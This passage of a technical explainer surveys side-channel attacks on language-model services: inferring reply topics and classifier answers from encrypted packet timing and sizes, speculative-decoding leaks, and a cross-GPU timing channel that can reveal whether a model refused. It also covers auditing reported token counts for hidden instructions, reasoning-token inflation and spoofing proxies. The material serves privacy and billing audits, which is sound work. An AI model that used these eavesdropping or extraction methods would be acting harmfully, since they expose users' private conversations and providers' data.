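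The token count also supplies only part of the signal. On Tower, each ratio alone gave a precision of about 70%, so an observer who knew the sizes of the request and the reply, but not the token count, would still usually identify the language. Russian, for example, uses two bytes per letter, so a Russian translation is far larger than the English original. A service that disguises its reply times would need to disguise the sizes as well.

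Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie calculated how much time and padding it would take to make every reply match the slowest and longest language. Tower's replies would take 93% longer on average, mainly because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages, and the text would need 67% padding. The other two models' replies would take only about 13% longer but need 108% padding, because those models support Hindi. They would prefer a tokeniser that encodes every language equally densely, but changing an existing model's tokeniser usually means retraining the model from scratch.

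### Identifying a classifier's answer

Many companies use language models to sort text into categories and ask for a short explanation with each answer. If the explanations for one category tend to be longer, an observer can use the token count to guess the answer. For example, when Google's Gemma 2 judged whether two arguments were similar, it wrote more if its answer was no.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie tested 12 such tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they used 200 inputs to find the token count, adjusted for input length, that best separated the two answers, then tested it on 200 more. Prompts for such tasks often include a few worked examples, and the researchers varied the length of the explanations in them. They got these results for the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

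| Explanations in the prompt's examples | Average precision (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Short for both answers | 63.1% |
| Long for both answers | 66.7% |
| Longer for the answer that the model already explains at greater length | 79.2% |
| Shorter for that answer | 55% |

A prompt writer can therefore make the leak much worse by accident. With examples that reinforced the model's habit, GPT-4o scored 86.9% and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 93.1%. Both averages cover only five tasks, which on Gemma 2 leaked slightly more than the full set of 12.

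Estimating token counts from reply times instead of using exact counts reduced precision only moderately, to 75.8% on Gemma 2 and 74.7% on GPT-4o over the internet. A rough estimate was enough because the observer only had to tell long explanations from short ones.

The test inputs were split evenly between the two categories, which is unusual in practice. Suppose a medical service flags one message in 20 as urgent, and an observer classifies 75% of both urgent and ordinary messages correctly. Only 14% of the messages the observer marks as urgent would actually be urgent. Repeated observations of the same person would help, as they did with translations.

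The researchers also tried a simple fix, asking the model for "a 60-word explanation". On three of the leakiest tasks, this cut precision from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o, but precision rose slightly on Gemma 2, from 79.3% to 80.3%. An operator therefore has to test such an instruction on the model it uses. It can do this without network equipment, because its own logs normally contain the category and token count of each reply. If no threshold on the count separates the categories, an observer who can only estimate the count is unlikely to do better.

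Reply length can also depend on information that a model never mentions. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave six commercial models a secret digit, told them to protect it, and sent them ordinary questions from a public collection. A decoder that used only reply length recovered the digit between 22% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 10% for guessing. Removing every digit from the replies before measuring them made little difference to accuracy, so printed digits did not explain the result. When the researchers retrained the decoder on shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to about chance.

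The decoder had seen all ten possible digits in training, and the test had only 80 cases. The experiment is good evidence that hidden context affects reply length, but it doesn't show that length could reveal a phone number. It also didn't involve network traffic, although a network observer can estimate a reply's length from the amount of data sent.

### How speculative decoding exposes easy and hard text

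Reply time also depends on what the model is writing, because many services speed up predictable text, usually with *speculative decoding*. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one step, which is much faster than writing them one by one. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The small model then starts a new draft from there.

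The tokens therefore come out in uneven groups. A draft of a stock phrase such as "talk to your doctor" may pass in full, while a draft of an unusual drug name may fail at the first token. With drafts of four tokens, a reply might come out in groups of 4, 4, 1, 2 and 4. NetEcho measured these bursts, which could reveal the topic of a reply even without token lengths.

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) was the first paper to show that outsiders could exploit this difference in speed. Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's replies to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and to hard ones, such as writing a program to check for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. Preview versions from the following winter were about 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo was twice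 as fast on them. Carlini and Nasr couldn't tell which technique OpenAI was using, but they didn't need to know for their purposes.

They then trained classifiers on the gaps between packets. On open systems with five different speed-up techniques, the classifiers distinguished medical conversations from programming ones 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after several exchanges. On ChatGPT's web page, where the classifier also used packet sizes, it made the same distinction from a single reply 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o. Guessing would be right half the time. In nearly half the cases, the classifier also identified which of ten languages a story was written in. It used only the first 400 packets of each reply, so total length couldn't have helped.

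With Claude 3 Opus, a classifier that had to tell two known prompts apart was at first right only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which distorted the timing. But each token had its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the researchers could work out from a packet's size how many tokens it held. Once they corrected the timing for this, accuracy rose to 100%.

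Timing patterns can go out of date quickly. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and reused them for a month. The classifiers' accuracy held up on Claude, declined gradually on GPT-4 Turbo, and dropped suddenly to chance on GPT-3.5 after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

### Recognising a question from the accepted drafts

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) used packet sizes instead of timing. If a server sends each group of accepted tokens in one packet, larger packets generally hold more tokens. The sequence of large and small packets can be enough for an observer to recognise a reply, even without an exact token count.

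The researchers imagined a medical chatbot that answers a fixed list of 50 questions. They recorded up to 30 replies to each question, trained a random forest on the packet sizes and tested it on five new replies per question. They tried four ways of drafting tokens. Guessing the question at random would be right 2% of the time.

| Method | Source of the drafts | Main model | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
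|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Matching passages in a store of past conversations | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | Llama 2 7B | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences that the model itself has produced | TinyLlama 1.1B | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The model's own internal features | Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The researchers ran the EAGLE test on a rented cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user, with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They then had vLLM send each token in its own packet and used only the gaps between packets. Accuracy at the lower temperature fell from 77.6% to 14.4%, and to 6.4% when they simulated a heavily loaded server with a statistical model. Packet sizes are therefore the stronger signal when a server sends each group of tokens together.

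All these tests used the exact questions the classifier had trained on. When ChatGPT rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE. In a more realistic test, the classifier trained on questions about 50 common diseases suggested by GPT-4o, and a guess counted as correct if the guessed disease had symptoms similar to those of the real one. REST scored 35 to 36% and the other two 23 to 25%, while random guesses from the same list scored 6%. A chatbot that offers a fixed menu of questions is therefore much more exposed than one that people can ask anything.

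Even if each token is padded to the same length, an observer can still tell a packet with four tokens from a packet with one, because it is larger. Wei and colleagues report attack accuracy above 50% with this padding. Combining the tokens from 20 steps before sending them reduced accuracy to about 10% for LADE and BiLD, but it was still 52% for REST. Only padding every packet to one fixed size reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

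Customers can also use speculative decoding to learn about the provider's data. REST drafts tokens from a store of past conversations, so tokens that arrive together must have come from that store. Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write text that was likely to match the store and collected about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. They recommend using only public data for drafting.

*Wiretapping LLMs* (2025), by Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, describes attacks of the same kind. Wei and colleagues cite it for inferring users' private attributes from the traffic of medical and financial applications.

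### Measuring reply length from another program on the server

Tenants normally can't measure the length of another tenant's reply, but *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception on servers whose graphics processors (GPUs) belong to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory, but they all share the server's main memory. When a model is too large for its GPU, the operator can keep part of it in main memory, and data then moves between the two while the model writes.

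The researchers' program ran on a neighbouring GPU and repeatedly timed reads of its own data in main memory. These reads slowed slightly while another customer's model was generating text, so the duration of the slowdown revealed the length of the reply. The program needed no access to that customer's data, network traffic or service.

When the researchers set the length of each reply in advance, the estimates ranked the replies with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for all five models tested. Without a preset length, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. These figures cover only the runs in which the program identified where one reply ended and the next began. For the three larger models, it did so in six of nine runs.

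The same measurement sometimes revealed whether a model had refused a request, since refusals are often short. On a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on answers, where guessing scores 0.5) was 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and a third run failed. The measurement didn't work on Mistral 7B because that model answered the forbidden requests at full length.

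The attack needs sustained traffic from the GPU to main memory and requests at least a couple of seconds apart. It failed when two replies overlapped. It also detected no activity on an unmodified production set-up of vLLM with LMCache, which stores intermediate results in main memory. A commercial API that serves many customers at once is therefore unlikely to be vulnerable. The risk is more realistic for a company that runs its own model on a shared, rented server and keeps part of the model in main memory. Such a company can ask the hosting provider to place other tenants on a different memory controller. This reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3.

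### Separating output length from cache timing

Cache timing can look similar in a test, but it reveals nothing about token lengths or reply length. It shows whether someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, explains that a matching prompt shortens the wait for the first token, whereas speculative decoding changes the speed of the reply. According to *Mirage*, one cache test yields a few bits at most, so an attacker who wants a longer text has to try many continuations of the same beginning.

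The two effects can interfere when an assessor measures only the total time. If a stored prompt saves 0.3 seconds and the model takes 30 milliseconds per token, the reply will seem ten tokens shorter than it is. The assessor should start every test prompt with different text so that the server has nothing to reuse. If the service streams its replies, the assessor can also subtract the delay before the first token from the total time.

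## Reading the token counts that an API reports

An API reports token counts with each reply, so customers don't have to estimate them from reply times. The counts determine the bill, and they can also reveal things the provider hasn't announced, such as the tokeniser behind an anonymous model or instructions someone has added to the customer's prompt. However, the company that sends the bill also supplies the counts, and some of them cover text the customer never sees.

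### What the usage fields contain

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints a complete response from OpenAI's o4-mini solving a short problem about the speed of a ship. The main usage fields in that response were:

| Field | Tokens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| prompt_tokens | 130 | Everything the model received, including markers and any hidden instructions |
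| cached_tokens | 0 | The part of the prompt for which the server reused stored results |
| completion_tokens | 2,950 | Everything the model wrote |
| reasoning_tokens | 2,624 | The part of the output that the customer can't see |
| total_tokens | 3,080 | Prompt and output together |

The visible answer took 326 tokens. The other 89% of the output was hidden reasoning, which OpenAI bills at the same rate as visible text.

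A customer can check the reported counts for visible text. If the tokeniser is public, the customer can run it on the same text, including the markers that the model's official template puts around each message. For a closed model, the customer can use the developer's own counting service, as Willison's online counter does for Claude, or send the same request directly to the developer and compare the counts.

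The next step is to compare the counts with the charge. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate the expected cost of a request as

$$C = (n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{cached}})\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cached}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where each $n$ is a token count and each $p$ a published price per token. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and the (invented) prices are $1 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones. The input should cost 0.28 cents. A gateway that ignored the discount would charge 1 cent, 3.6 times as much, even if it reported the total correctly.

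Lin and colleagues applied this check to ten commercial gateways and found that some departed from their announced prices. They set the cached count to zero for any gateway that doesn't offer a cache discount, so such a gateway can pass the check even though its customers pay more than they would if they bought from the developer.

### The constant-difference test

A prompt's token count covers the customer's text and whatever the service adds to it. If two services use the same tokeniser, the difference between their counts for the same text shows how many more tokens one service adds than the other.

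Let $T(x)$ be the number of tokens in a text $x$. Service A puts a fixed hidden text $s_A$ before every prompt $u$, and service B puts $s_B$. Their reported counts are

$$c_A(u) = T(s_A) + T(u), \qquad c_B(u) = T(s_B) + T(u)$$

so that

$$c_A(u) - c_B(u) = T(s_A) - T(s_B)$$

If APIs A and B use the same tokeniser and each adds a fixed number of tokens to every prompt, the difference between their reported counts doesn't depend on the prompt. Suppose A adds 80 tokens and B adds 5. A 20-token prompt produces counts of 100 and 25, and a 400-token prompt produces 480 and 405, so the difference is 75 both times. If B used a different tokeniser that split the same prompts into 22 and 430 tokens, the differences would be 73 and 45.

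The equations hold only if both services report accurate counts, the hidden text has the same length every time, and no token spans the end of the hidden text and the start of the prompt. In the ten-merge toy vocabulary from the first section, a hidden text ending in "new" followed by a prompt beginning with "est" could produce the single token "newest", making the total one lower than the sum of the two texts' separate counts. Chat templates normally prevent this by putting a special marker between the two texts.

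If the differences vary, the tokenisers differ or at least one of these assumptions is false. If they don't vary, two different tokenisers may still have happened to agree on the texts tested, so the choice of texts matters.

People used token counts to identify anonymous models before anyone formalised the test. In *Identifying Pony Alpha* (February 2026), davedean tried to check whether the anonymous model Pony Alpha was Zhipu AI's forthcoming GLM-5, reasoning that developers can't easily hide a tokeniser and rarely change it. The model turned out to be GLM-5.

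### The Ox Alpha case

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, free and with no named maker. Users tried about 300 times to get the model to identify itself, but never got a credible answer. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) used it as a live test of a method for identifying such models. Unlike the classifiers for encrypted traffic described earlier, the method needs no training data, only an account and a list of candidate models.

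Xi first compared Ox Alpha's published settings with those of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue. Only six had the same limits on prompt and reply length. Xi then sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and several candidates and subtracted each candidate's prompt token count from Ox Alpha's.

| Candidate | Difference on three short questions | Difference over all the texts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
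| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

On the short questions alone, all five candidates looked like matches if an auditor allows a spread of two tokens, as Xi did for that comparison. The longer Chinese and English texts ruled out the last three. Token counts for short questions probably agree because the questions consist mostly of common words, which nearly every tokeniser keeps whole. Longer texts contain more names, rare words and unusual punctuation, where vocabularies differ.

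On 26 August Zhipu AI announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. The next day Xi repeated four of the texts through OpenRouter and on Zhipu's own API, and compared the counts with those recorded for Ox Alpha on 23 August. On both services, each text took 75 fewer tokens than before. A short English question fell from 102 tokens to 27, and a long English text from 197 to 122. The extra 75 tokens on Ox Alpha were probably hidden instructions, perhaps including one to use the codename, since the public version readily identified itself as GLM.

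The test identified the model family but not the specific model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 matched equally well, so Xi relied on the published settings to choose between them. The tokeniser also didn't reveal that GLM-5.3-Flash has a new architecture. Xi hadn't predicted the Flash variant and doesn't claim to have.

Xi's case is also less independent than a public forecast, because the evidence is dated files that Xi kept, not a prediction published before the announcement. Other users had already noticed the constant difference, and their investigation, which used more than 600 requests, reached the same family. This agreement makes the result more credible, but Ox Alpha is still the only anonymous model on which Xi ran the full method and later learned the answer.

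In Xi's records, Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens for one text on one request and 20 on another, while the GLM models always reported 30. Only the count of 105 matches the difference of 75. Xi discards any text for which the target's count changes between identical requests. An auditor needs to apply this rule before comparing candidates, because an auditor who later dropped only the mismatched texts could make almost any candidate fit.

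### A test on pairs set aside in advance

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested the idea on 24 pairs of models through OpenRouter. In half the pairs, both models belonged to the same named family, such as two sizes of Gemma 4. Chen used 12 pairs to develop the test and set the other 12 aside until its rules were final.

For each pair of models, Chen sent 30 texts to both and repeated the set three times. The texts included English, Chinese, source code, emoji, web addresses and runs of spaces. The score was the share of texts that produced the most common difference in token count, so a pair with a constant difference scored 1. Chen counted a pair as a match if its average score was at least 0.725.

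On the 12 development pairs, every true match scored at least 0.79 and every unrelated pair scored at most 0.53. The results on the other 12 pairs were much worse.

| | Development pairs | Holdout pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with enough data | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| True matches found | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Unrelated pairs rejected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Chen's test missed the match between two versions of Qwen3.8, which scored 0.54, and the one between dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43. A threshold low enough to catch the DeepSeek pair would also have matched at least one unrelated development pair, which scored higher. With only four true matches in the sample, the test could plausibly find anywhere from 15% to 85% of the matches in a larger one.

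Part of the explanation is that Chen tested a broader claim than Xi did. Models sold under one family name don't always share a tokeniser, and when they don't, a tokeniser test can't show that they are related. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for example, use different tokenisers.

The DeepSeek result is harder to explain. DeepSeek's V4 models split plain text exactly as V3 does, according to the comparison by Arimbur and colleagues described earlier. If that also holds for the two releases Chen tested, something else must have changed the counts, such as the message template, the accounting or the company that hosted the model. Chen's data don't show what it was.

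Even among the development pairs, which separated perfectly, only three of the six true matches had the same difference for every text in every repetition. One pair of Qwen3 models scored 0.67 in one repetition and 1 in another. Xi's stricter rule, which requires exact equality, would have missed some of these pairs unless the auditor could trace the mismatches to unstable texts and discard them.

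Half the holdout pairs dropped out for practical reasons. Some requests hit limits on calls per minute, and one model wasn't available under the account's privacy settings. In 157 cases the service answered successfully but reported no prompt count, and one Gemini model never reported a count. Chen rightly recorded these pairs as having no result, because counting a missing figure as a mismatch can make an ordinary outage look like evidence that a provider has swapped the model.

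### What a result proves

The two studies support a fairly narrow reading of the test. The table sets out how an auditor can interpret each outcome.

| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same difference on many long, varied texts | Both services use the same tokeniser and treat prompts in a consistent way | Whether the models have the same size, weights or maker |
| Same difference on short texts only | Very little | Whether the tokenisers match |
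| Difference varies, although each service's own counts are stable | The tokenisers, hidden text or accounting differ | Which of these differs, and whether the models are related |
| A service's count changes between identical requests | The service handles prompts inconsistently | Everything about the model |
| No counts | Nothing | Everything |

A match can link products from different companies. Sarvam-M gives the same counts as Mistral-Nemo because Sarvam built it on a model from Mistral. A match can therefore help a buyer learn what a branded model derives from, but it would mislead a buyer who used it to identify the company. The test also doesn't reveal the contents of either tokeniser's vocabulary, and the next section covers methods for that.

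Running the test costs very little. Chen limited every reply to one token, since only the prompt count matters. Xi's full procedure took about 100 requests and 10,000 prompt tokens, which would cost a few cents at GLM-5.3-Flash's list price. An observer can therefore reasonably run it several times over a few days and include at least one model known to be unrelated. If the unrelated model also shows a constant difference, the texts are too short or too similar.

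The same comparison can detect a change over time. In a controlled experiment, Xi compared the token counts from an endpoint labelled GLM-5.3 with those from a reference copy. At first the counts were identical. When Xi switched the endpoint to GPT-4o mini without changing its label, the differences ranged from −7 to 23 tokens. A customer who stores the counts for a fixed set of texts can repeat this check every day, but the check won't detect a switch to a smaller model with the same tokeniser.

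### Detecting instructions added by a provider

An auditor who knows the tokeniser and the official message template can calculate the expected token count without comparing against a second service. If the reported count is always higher, that suggests someone on the path to the model has added text.

*AgentProv* applied this check to OpenRouter in 2026. Of 358 endpoints, 127 corresponded to a published tokeniser, and 84 of these had a template that let the researchers recompute the count. They scanned the 75 of those 84 that served open-weight chat models. They sent each endpoint four messages, three times each, ranging from an empty message to a 20-token text to continue.

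On the realistic messages, 44% of the endpoints (33 of 75) reported a count that departed from the official template. Most of these departures don't point to hidden instructions. Some endpoints used a leaner template than the official one, and others gave different counts for identical requests. Nine endpoints showed the same positive surplus every time:

- 25 tokens on Llama 3.2 3B
- 12 tokens on Mixtral 8x22B
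- 7 tokens on Gemma 3n E4B
- 6 tokens on Hunyuan A13B
- 1 token on each of five others, including Qwen3 14B and GLM-4.5V

The paper treats all nine as cases of hidden content. Twenty-five extra tokens are enough for a sentence or two of instructions, but a single extra token is more likely to be a marker or line break. The scan is therefore good evidence of added instructions on perhaps one to four endpoints, and weaker evidence on the rest.

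A few added tokens can still mislead an auditor who tries to identify a model from its replies. In a controlled experiment, *AgentProv* tested five unchanged models with an added system message of one, about five or about 50 tokens. Two published identity tests that compare the wording of replies wrongly reported a different model in 10 and 8 of the 15 cases, respectively. The first was wrong for three of the five models even when the added message was a single space. The paper's own test, which compares the tools a model chooses to call, was wrong once.

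The surplus is therefore a reason for caution before accusing a provider of substitution, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. On nine real endpoints, the first of the two text-based tests rejected all five that had a surplus and three of the four that didn't.

The check would miss instructions that the provider adds but leaves out of the reported count, and template changes that keep the number of tokens the same. Auditors also can't recompute the count for Claude or Gemini locally, so an auditor who suspects a reseller has to compare the reseller's count with the one from the developer's own API.

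### What a count of hidden reasoning shows

In the o4-mini example, the provider reports that the model used 2,624 reasoning tokens. The customer usually sees only a summary of that reasoning, or nothing. Running a tokeniser on the summary can't verify the count, because the summary has a different length from the original.

Wang and colleagues cite a test run of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of puzzles, which used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They attribute more than 60% of the cost to hidden reasoning, so overstating the hidden token count by 30% would have added over $12,000. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence that OpenAI misreports anything.

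Customers can roughly check a reported count with the timing formula from the previous section. If a model writes a token every 30 milliseconds, 2,950 tokens take about 88 seconds. If a reply with that count arrived complete after 20 seconds, it would imply nearly 150 tokens per second, which the customer can compare with the speed of the visible text. This check can expose an absurd count but not a modest exaggeration, because the model may generate reasoning tokens faster than the answer and a dishonest provider could delay the reply.

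Two research systems try to check the reported count of hidden reasoning tokens. CoIn requires the provider to commit to its hidden text without revealing it, and PALACE estimates how long the reasoning should have been.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the provider divide the reasoning into blocks, for example of 256 tokens. For every token, the provider computes a fingerprint from two lists of numbers, one for the token and one for its block. An outside auditor chooses the model that produces these lists. The provider then puts the fingerprints in a hash tree, which repeatedly turns two values into one short code until a single code remains. Changing any fingerprint would change that final code, so the provider can't alter the fingerprints after handing it over.

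The auditor checks a bill by picking some tokens at random, asking for their fingerprints and the neighbouring codes in the tree, and using these to recalculate the final code. For 2,624 tokens, the tree has 4,096 places (the next power of two), and each check needs 12 neighbouring codes. These checks show that the provider committed to enough tokens to match the bill, but not that the tokens mean anything. Two small neural networks therefore test whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

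CoIn detected inflation more reliably when the provider added more tokens. It caught 94.7% of cases on average when there were three invented tokens for every real one, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were false. The first network also misclassified about 17% of honest samples, and the second about 12%. Reasoning models explore ideas that lead nowhere, so genuine reasoning can look irrelevant to the final answer.

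If CoIn wrongly flags an honest provider, the provider is supposed to settle the dispute by revealing the original reasoning, which it wanted to keep secret. CoIn also requires the provider to take part from the start, so a customer can't run it on an ordinary commercial API.

**PALACE**, by Wang and colleagues from the same university group, is designed to let customers estimate the number of hidden reasoning tokens without the provider's help on each request. Its predictor is a small language model trained to estimate the number from a question and its answer. A separate classifier first sorts the question by subject, and PALACE then uses the version of the predictor tuned for that subject. The training data came from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, whose reasoning is visible.

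A prediction counted as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. For a reply with 2,624 reasoning tokens, any prediction from about 1,760 to 3,490 would pass. These results are for a predictor based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Subject | Correct within 33% | Average error per reply | Error in the total over many replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 18% | 5% |
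| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Programming | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

PALACE isn't accurate enough to challenge the bill for a single reply in the last three subjects, where about four in ten honestly counted replies fall outside the tolerance. The totals are more useful because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But an 8% error on the hidden part of the $66,772 bill would still be about $3,200, and a provider that overstated its counts by less than the usual error would probably go unnoticed.

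PALACE also needs samples of reasoning from the provider's models to learn how long that reasoning usually is. Wang and colleagues assume that the provider releases samples that an auditor can verify, but customers can't obtain them if the provider refuses.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both systems against a dishonest provider and found that their central weakness was this dependence on evidence the provider produces. A provider could report more than ten times the true amount of reasoning and still pass CoIn. It could also raise PALACE's predicted length to more than three times the original by influencing the material that PALACE learned from.

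Even if customers could see all the reasoning, they couldn't fully verify the token count, because the same text can correspond to several sequences of tokens. In the toy vocabulary, *lowest* normally takes two tokens, "low" and "est", but a model could also write it as "l", "o", "w" and "est". An auditor who sees only the word can't prove which sequence the model produced. Hoque and colleagues exploited this ambiguity in a third auditing system and overstated counts by about half without detection, although the auditor could read the full text.

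They conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence outside the provider's control. They suggest hardware that certifies which computation ran, mathematical proofs of the computation, and a third party that repeats it. Until a provider offers such evidence, a customer can set a spending limit and watch for sudden changes in the average reasoning count for similar requests, though neither measure shows that any particular count is correct.

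### When a gateway omits or changes the counts

A gateway can remove the usage fields or pass on only some of them. Chen's 157 replies without a count came through OpenRouter. Xi had the same problem with Big Pickle, an anonymous model that had been available on OpenCode Zen for more than eight months. Without usable prompt counts, Xi had only the published settings as evidence. These matched two versions of GLM-5, and Xi reported the match with low to medium confidence.

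*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether relays, which resell access to other companies' models, report the same token counts as the original developer. The researchers sent identical requests to the official APIs and to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official APIs.

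The researchers could see the account balance at six services, and each charge matched the reported tokens at the listed price to the cent. One of the six had reported a surplus, so its customers paid for the extra tokens, and checking only the arithmetic of the bill would not have revealed this.

The surplus may have been real. A relay might send long instructions or tool descriptions with every request, which the model would have to process. The relay might also have raised the reported count without sending anything extra. Wu and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations from outside, and they don't accuse any relay of fraud. They chose the relays by availability, not at random, so five in 20 isn't an estimate for the whole market.

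The constant-difference test still works after some changes by a gateway, such as adding 50 tokens to every count, because the difference between two models remains constant. But a gateway operator who knows about the test can defeat it. Xi set up a proxy that claimed to serve GLM-5.3, passed the requests to a Kimi model and replaced the prompt counts with those GLM-5.3 would have given. The difference was zero for every text, as it would have been if the proxy had really served GLM-5.3.

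Xi noticed the substitution only because the model, when asked, said it was Kimi. Asking would probably fail with a model instructed to conceal its name, as Ox Alpha was. A buyer who suspects deliberate deception therefore needs a test that doesn't use reported counts. The tool-choice test in *AgentProv* is one option when the developer's own API is available for comparison.

Changes in the cached count can reveal another kind of substitution. Lin and colleagues hold a 25-turn conversation with each model and track how much of the prompt the gateway reports as cached. The figure should rise as the conversation grows, because the server can reuse its earlier work. If it suddenly falls, the gateway may have moved the conversation to another model or to another server running the same model, so the drop is only a reason to look further.

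A provider can overcharge even when its token counts are accurate, by making the model write more than it otherwise would. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* describes a test for this, in which the customer sends the same question twice, once as it is and once with a request for a longer answer. Normally the second reply is much longer, but the request adds much less if a hidden instruction has already lengthened the first reply.

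The test uses 20 questions and 40 requests. On four open models it raised false alarms less than 2% of the time on average. It flagged seven of the 15 commercial services the researchers tried it on. They caution that they couldn't see how the services worked and that a flag doesn't prove manipulation.

Another reason for caution is that the newer models may respond less to a request for more detail. None of the four services that offered GPT-4o mini was flagged, while all seven flagged services offered versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6. A customer could test this explanation by sending the same 40 requests to OpenAI directly. If the official service is also flagged, the flag reflects the model's behavior and is not evidence about the reseller.

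## Recovering an unpublished tokeniser from counts and boundaries

Many checks on a bill need a tokeniser that the auditor can run, and Anthropic hasn't published one for any model since Claude 2. Customers have still recovered much of the unpublished tokeniser. When a service streams one token at a time, they can see where each token ends, and when it counts tokens on request, they can get the count for any string. Both methods need only an ordinary account.

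### Reading the pieces as they arrive

In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr (2024) asked Claude 3, soon after its release, to repeat a string and looked at the pieces in which the reply arrived. To check whether the pieces were just whole words, they chose "asdfasdfasdf", which has no spaces and which OpenAI's tokeniser splits into several tokens. Claude's reply still arrived in several pieces.

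Two checks suggested that the fragments were tokens. When the researchers limited the reply to one token, Claude returned "as", and with a limit of two it returned "asdf", so the second token was "df". The output count in the API's usage field was also always three higher than the number of fragments, and the three extra tokens may be start and end markers.

The method needs a model that copies text exactly, and the customer pays for every output token. It also shows how the model split the string when generating it, which may differ from how the tokeniser would split the same string in a prompt. Rando and Tramèr describe their result as very likely a close approximation. If a provider grouped tokens in its stream, customers could not see the individual tokens there, but they could still repeat the request with a limit of one token, then two, then three, and see what text each step added.

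### Testing candidates with a free counter

Anthropic also offers a free counting service. According to Anthropic's *Count tokens in a Message*, it returns a single total for the whole request, without token boundaries. The total includes a *frame*, the tokens that the service adds around the customer's text. If the total for a string is exactly one token more than the frame, the string is probably an entry in the vocabulary.

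*Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* (February 2026) explains how the developer of the program ctoc tested 276,640 candidate strings this way. The developer first assumed that the frame never changes. For Claude Sonnet 4, the message "a" had a count of 8 tokens, which implies a frame of 7. A three-digit number such as "916" had a count of 9, which seemed to leave two tokens for the number. But the frame is 8 when a message begins with a digit, so "916" is a single token. Because of this mistake, the developer had rejected 1,006 genuine tokens, almost all of them three-digit numbers.

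The service also ignores line breaks at the end of a message, so a closing bracket followed by a line break could look like one token when it was two. This added 683 false entries to the list.

The developer fixed both problems by putting each candidate between two section signs (§), which do not merge with their neighbours. Every message then begins and ends with the same character, and the candidate's own count is

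$$n(x) = \text{count}(§x§) - \text{count}(§§)$$

Suppose the service reports 9 tokens for "§§", seven for the frame and one for each sign. If it reports 10 for "§916§", then "916" takes 10 − 9 = 1 token. The ctoc report gives two tokens for "hel" and one for "hell", so their totals between the signs would be 11 and 10. Because a longer string can take fewer tokens, adding letters until the count rises can miss vocabulary entries.

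Most of the successful candidates came from vocabularies that were already public. GPT-4's vocabulary supplied about 29,000 of the 36,495 confirmed entries, presumably because developers train their tokenisers on similar text. *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0* describes a separately maintained copy of ctoc that reached 38,360 entries after testing about 485,000 candidates. If that copy kept all the original entries, the last 208,000 candidates added fewer than 2,000 entries.

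To estimate a count, ctoc repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the text. For one of its own source files it estimated 2,409 tokens, 3% more than the 2,331 that Anthropic's service counted. A more thorough search for the split with the fewest tokens removed only 3 of the 78 surplus tokens, so the developer attributed the surplus to missing entries rather than the method of splitting. Across all the test files, Anthropic's count was 95 to 96% of the estimate for code and 99% for English prose.

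### Marks for words and capitals

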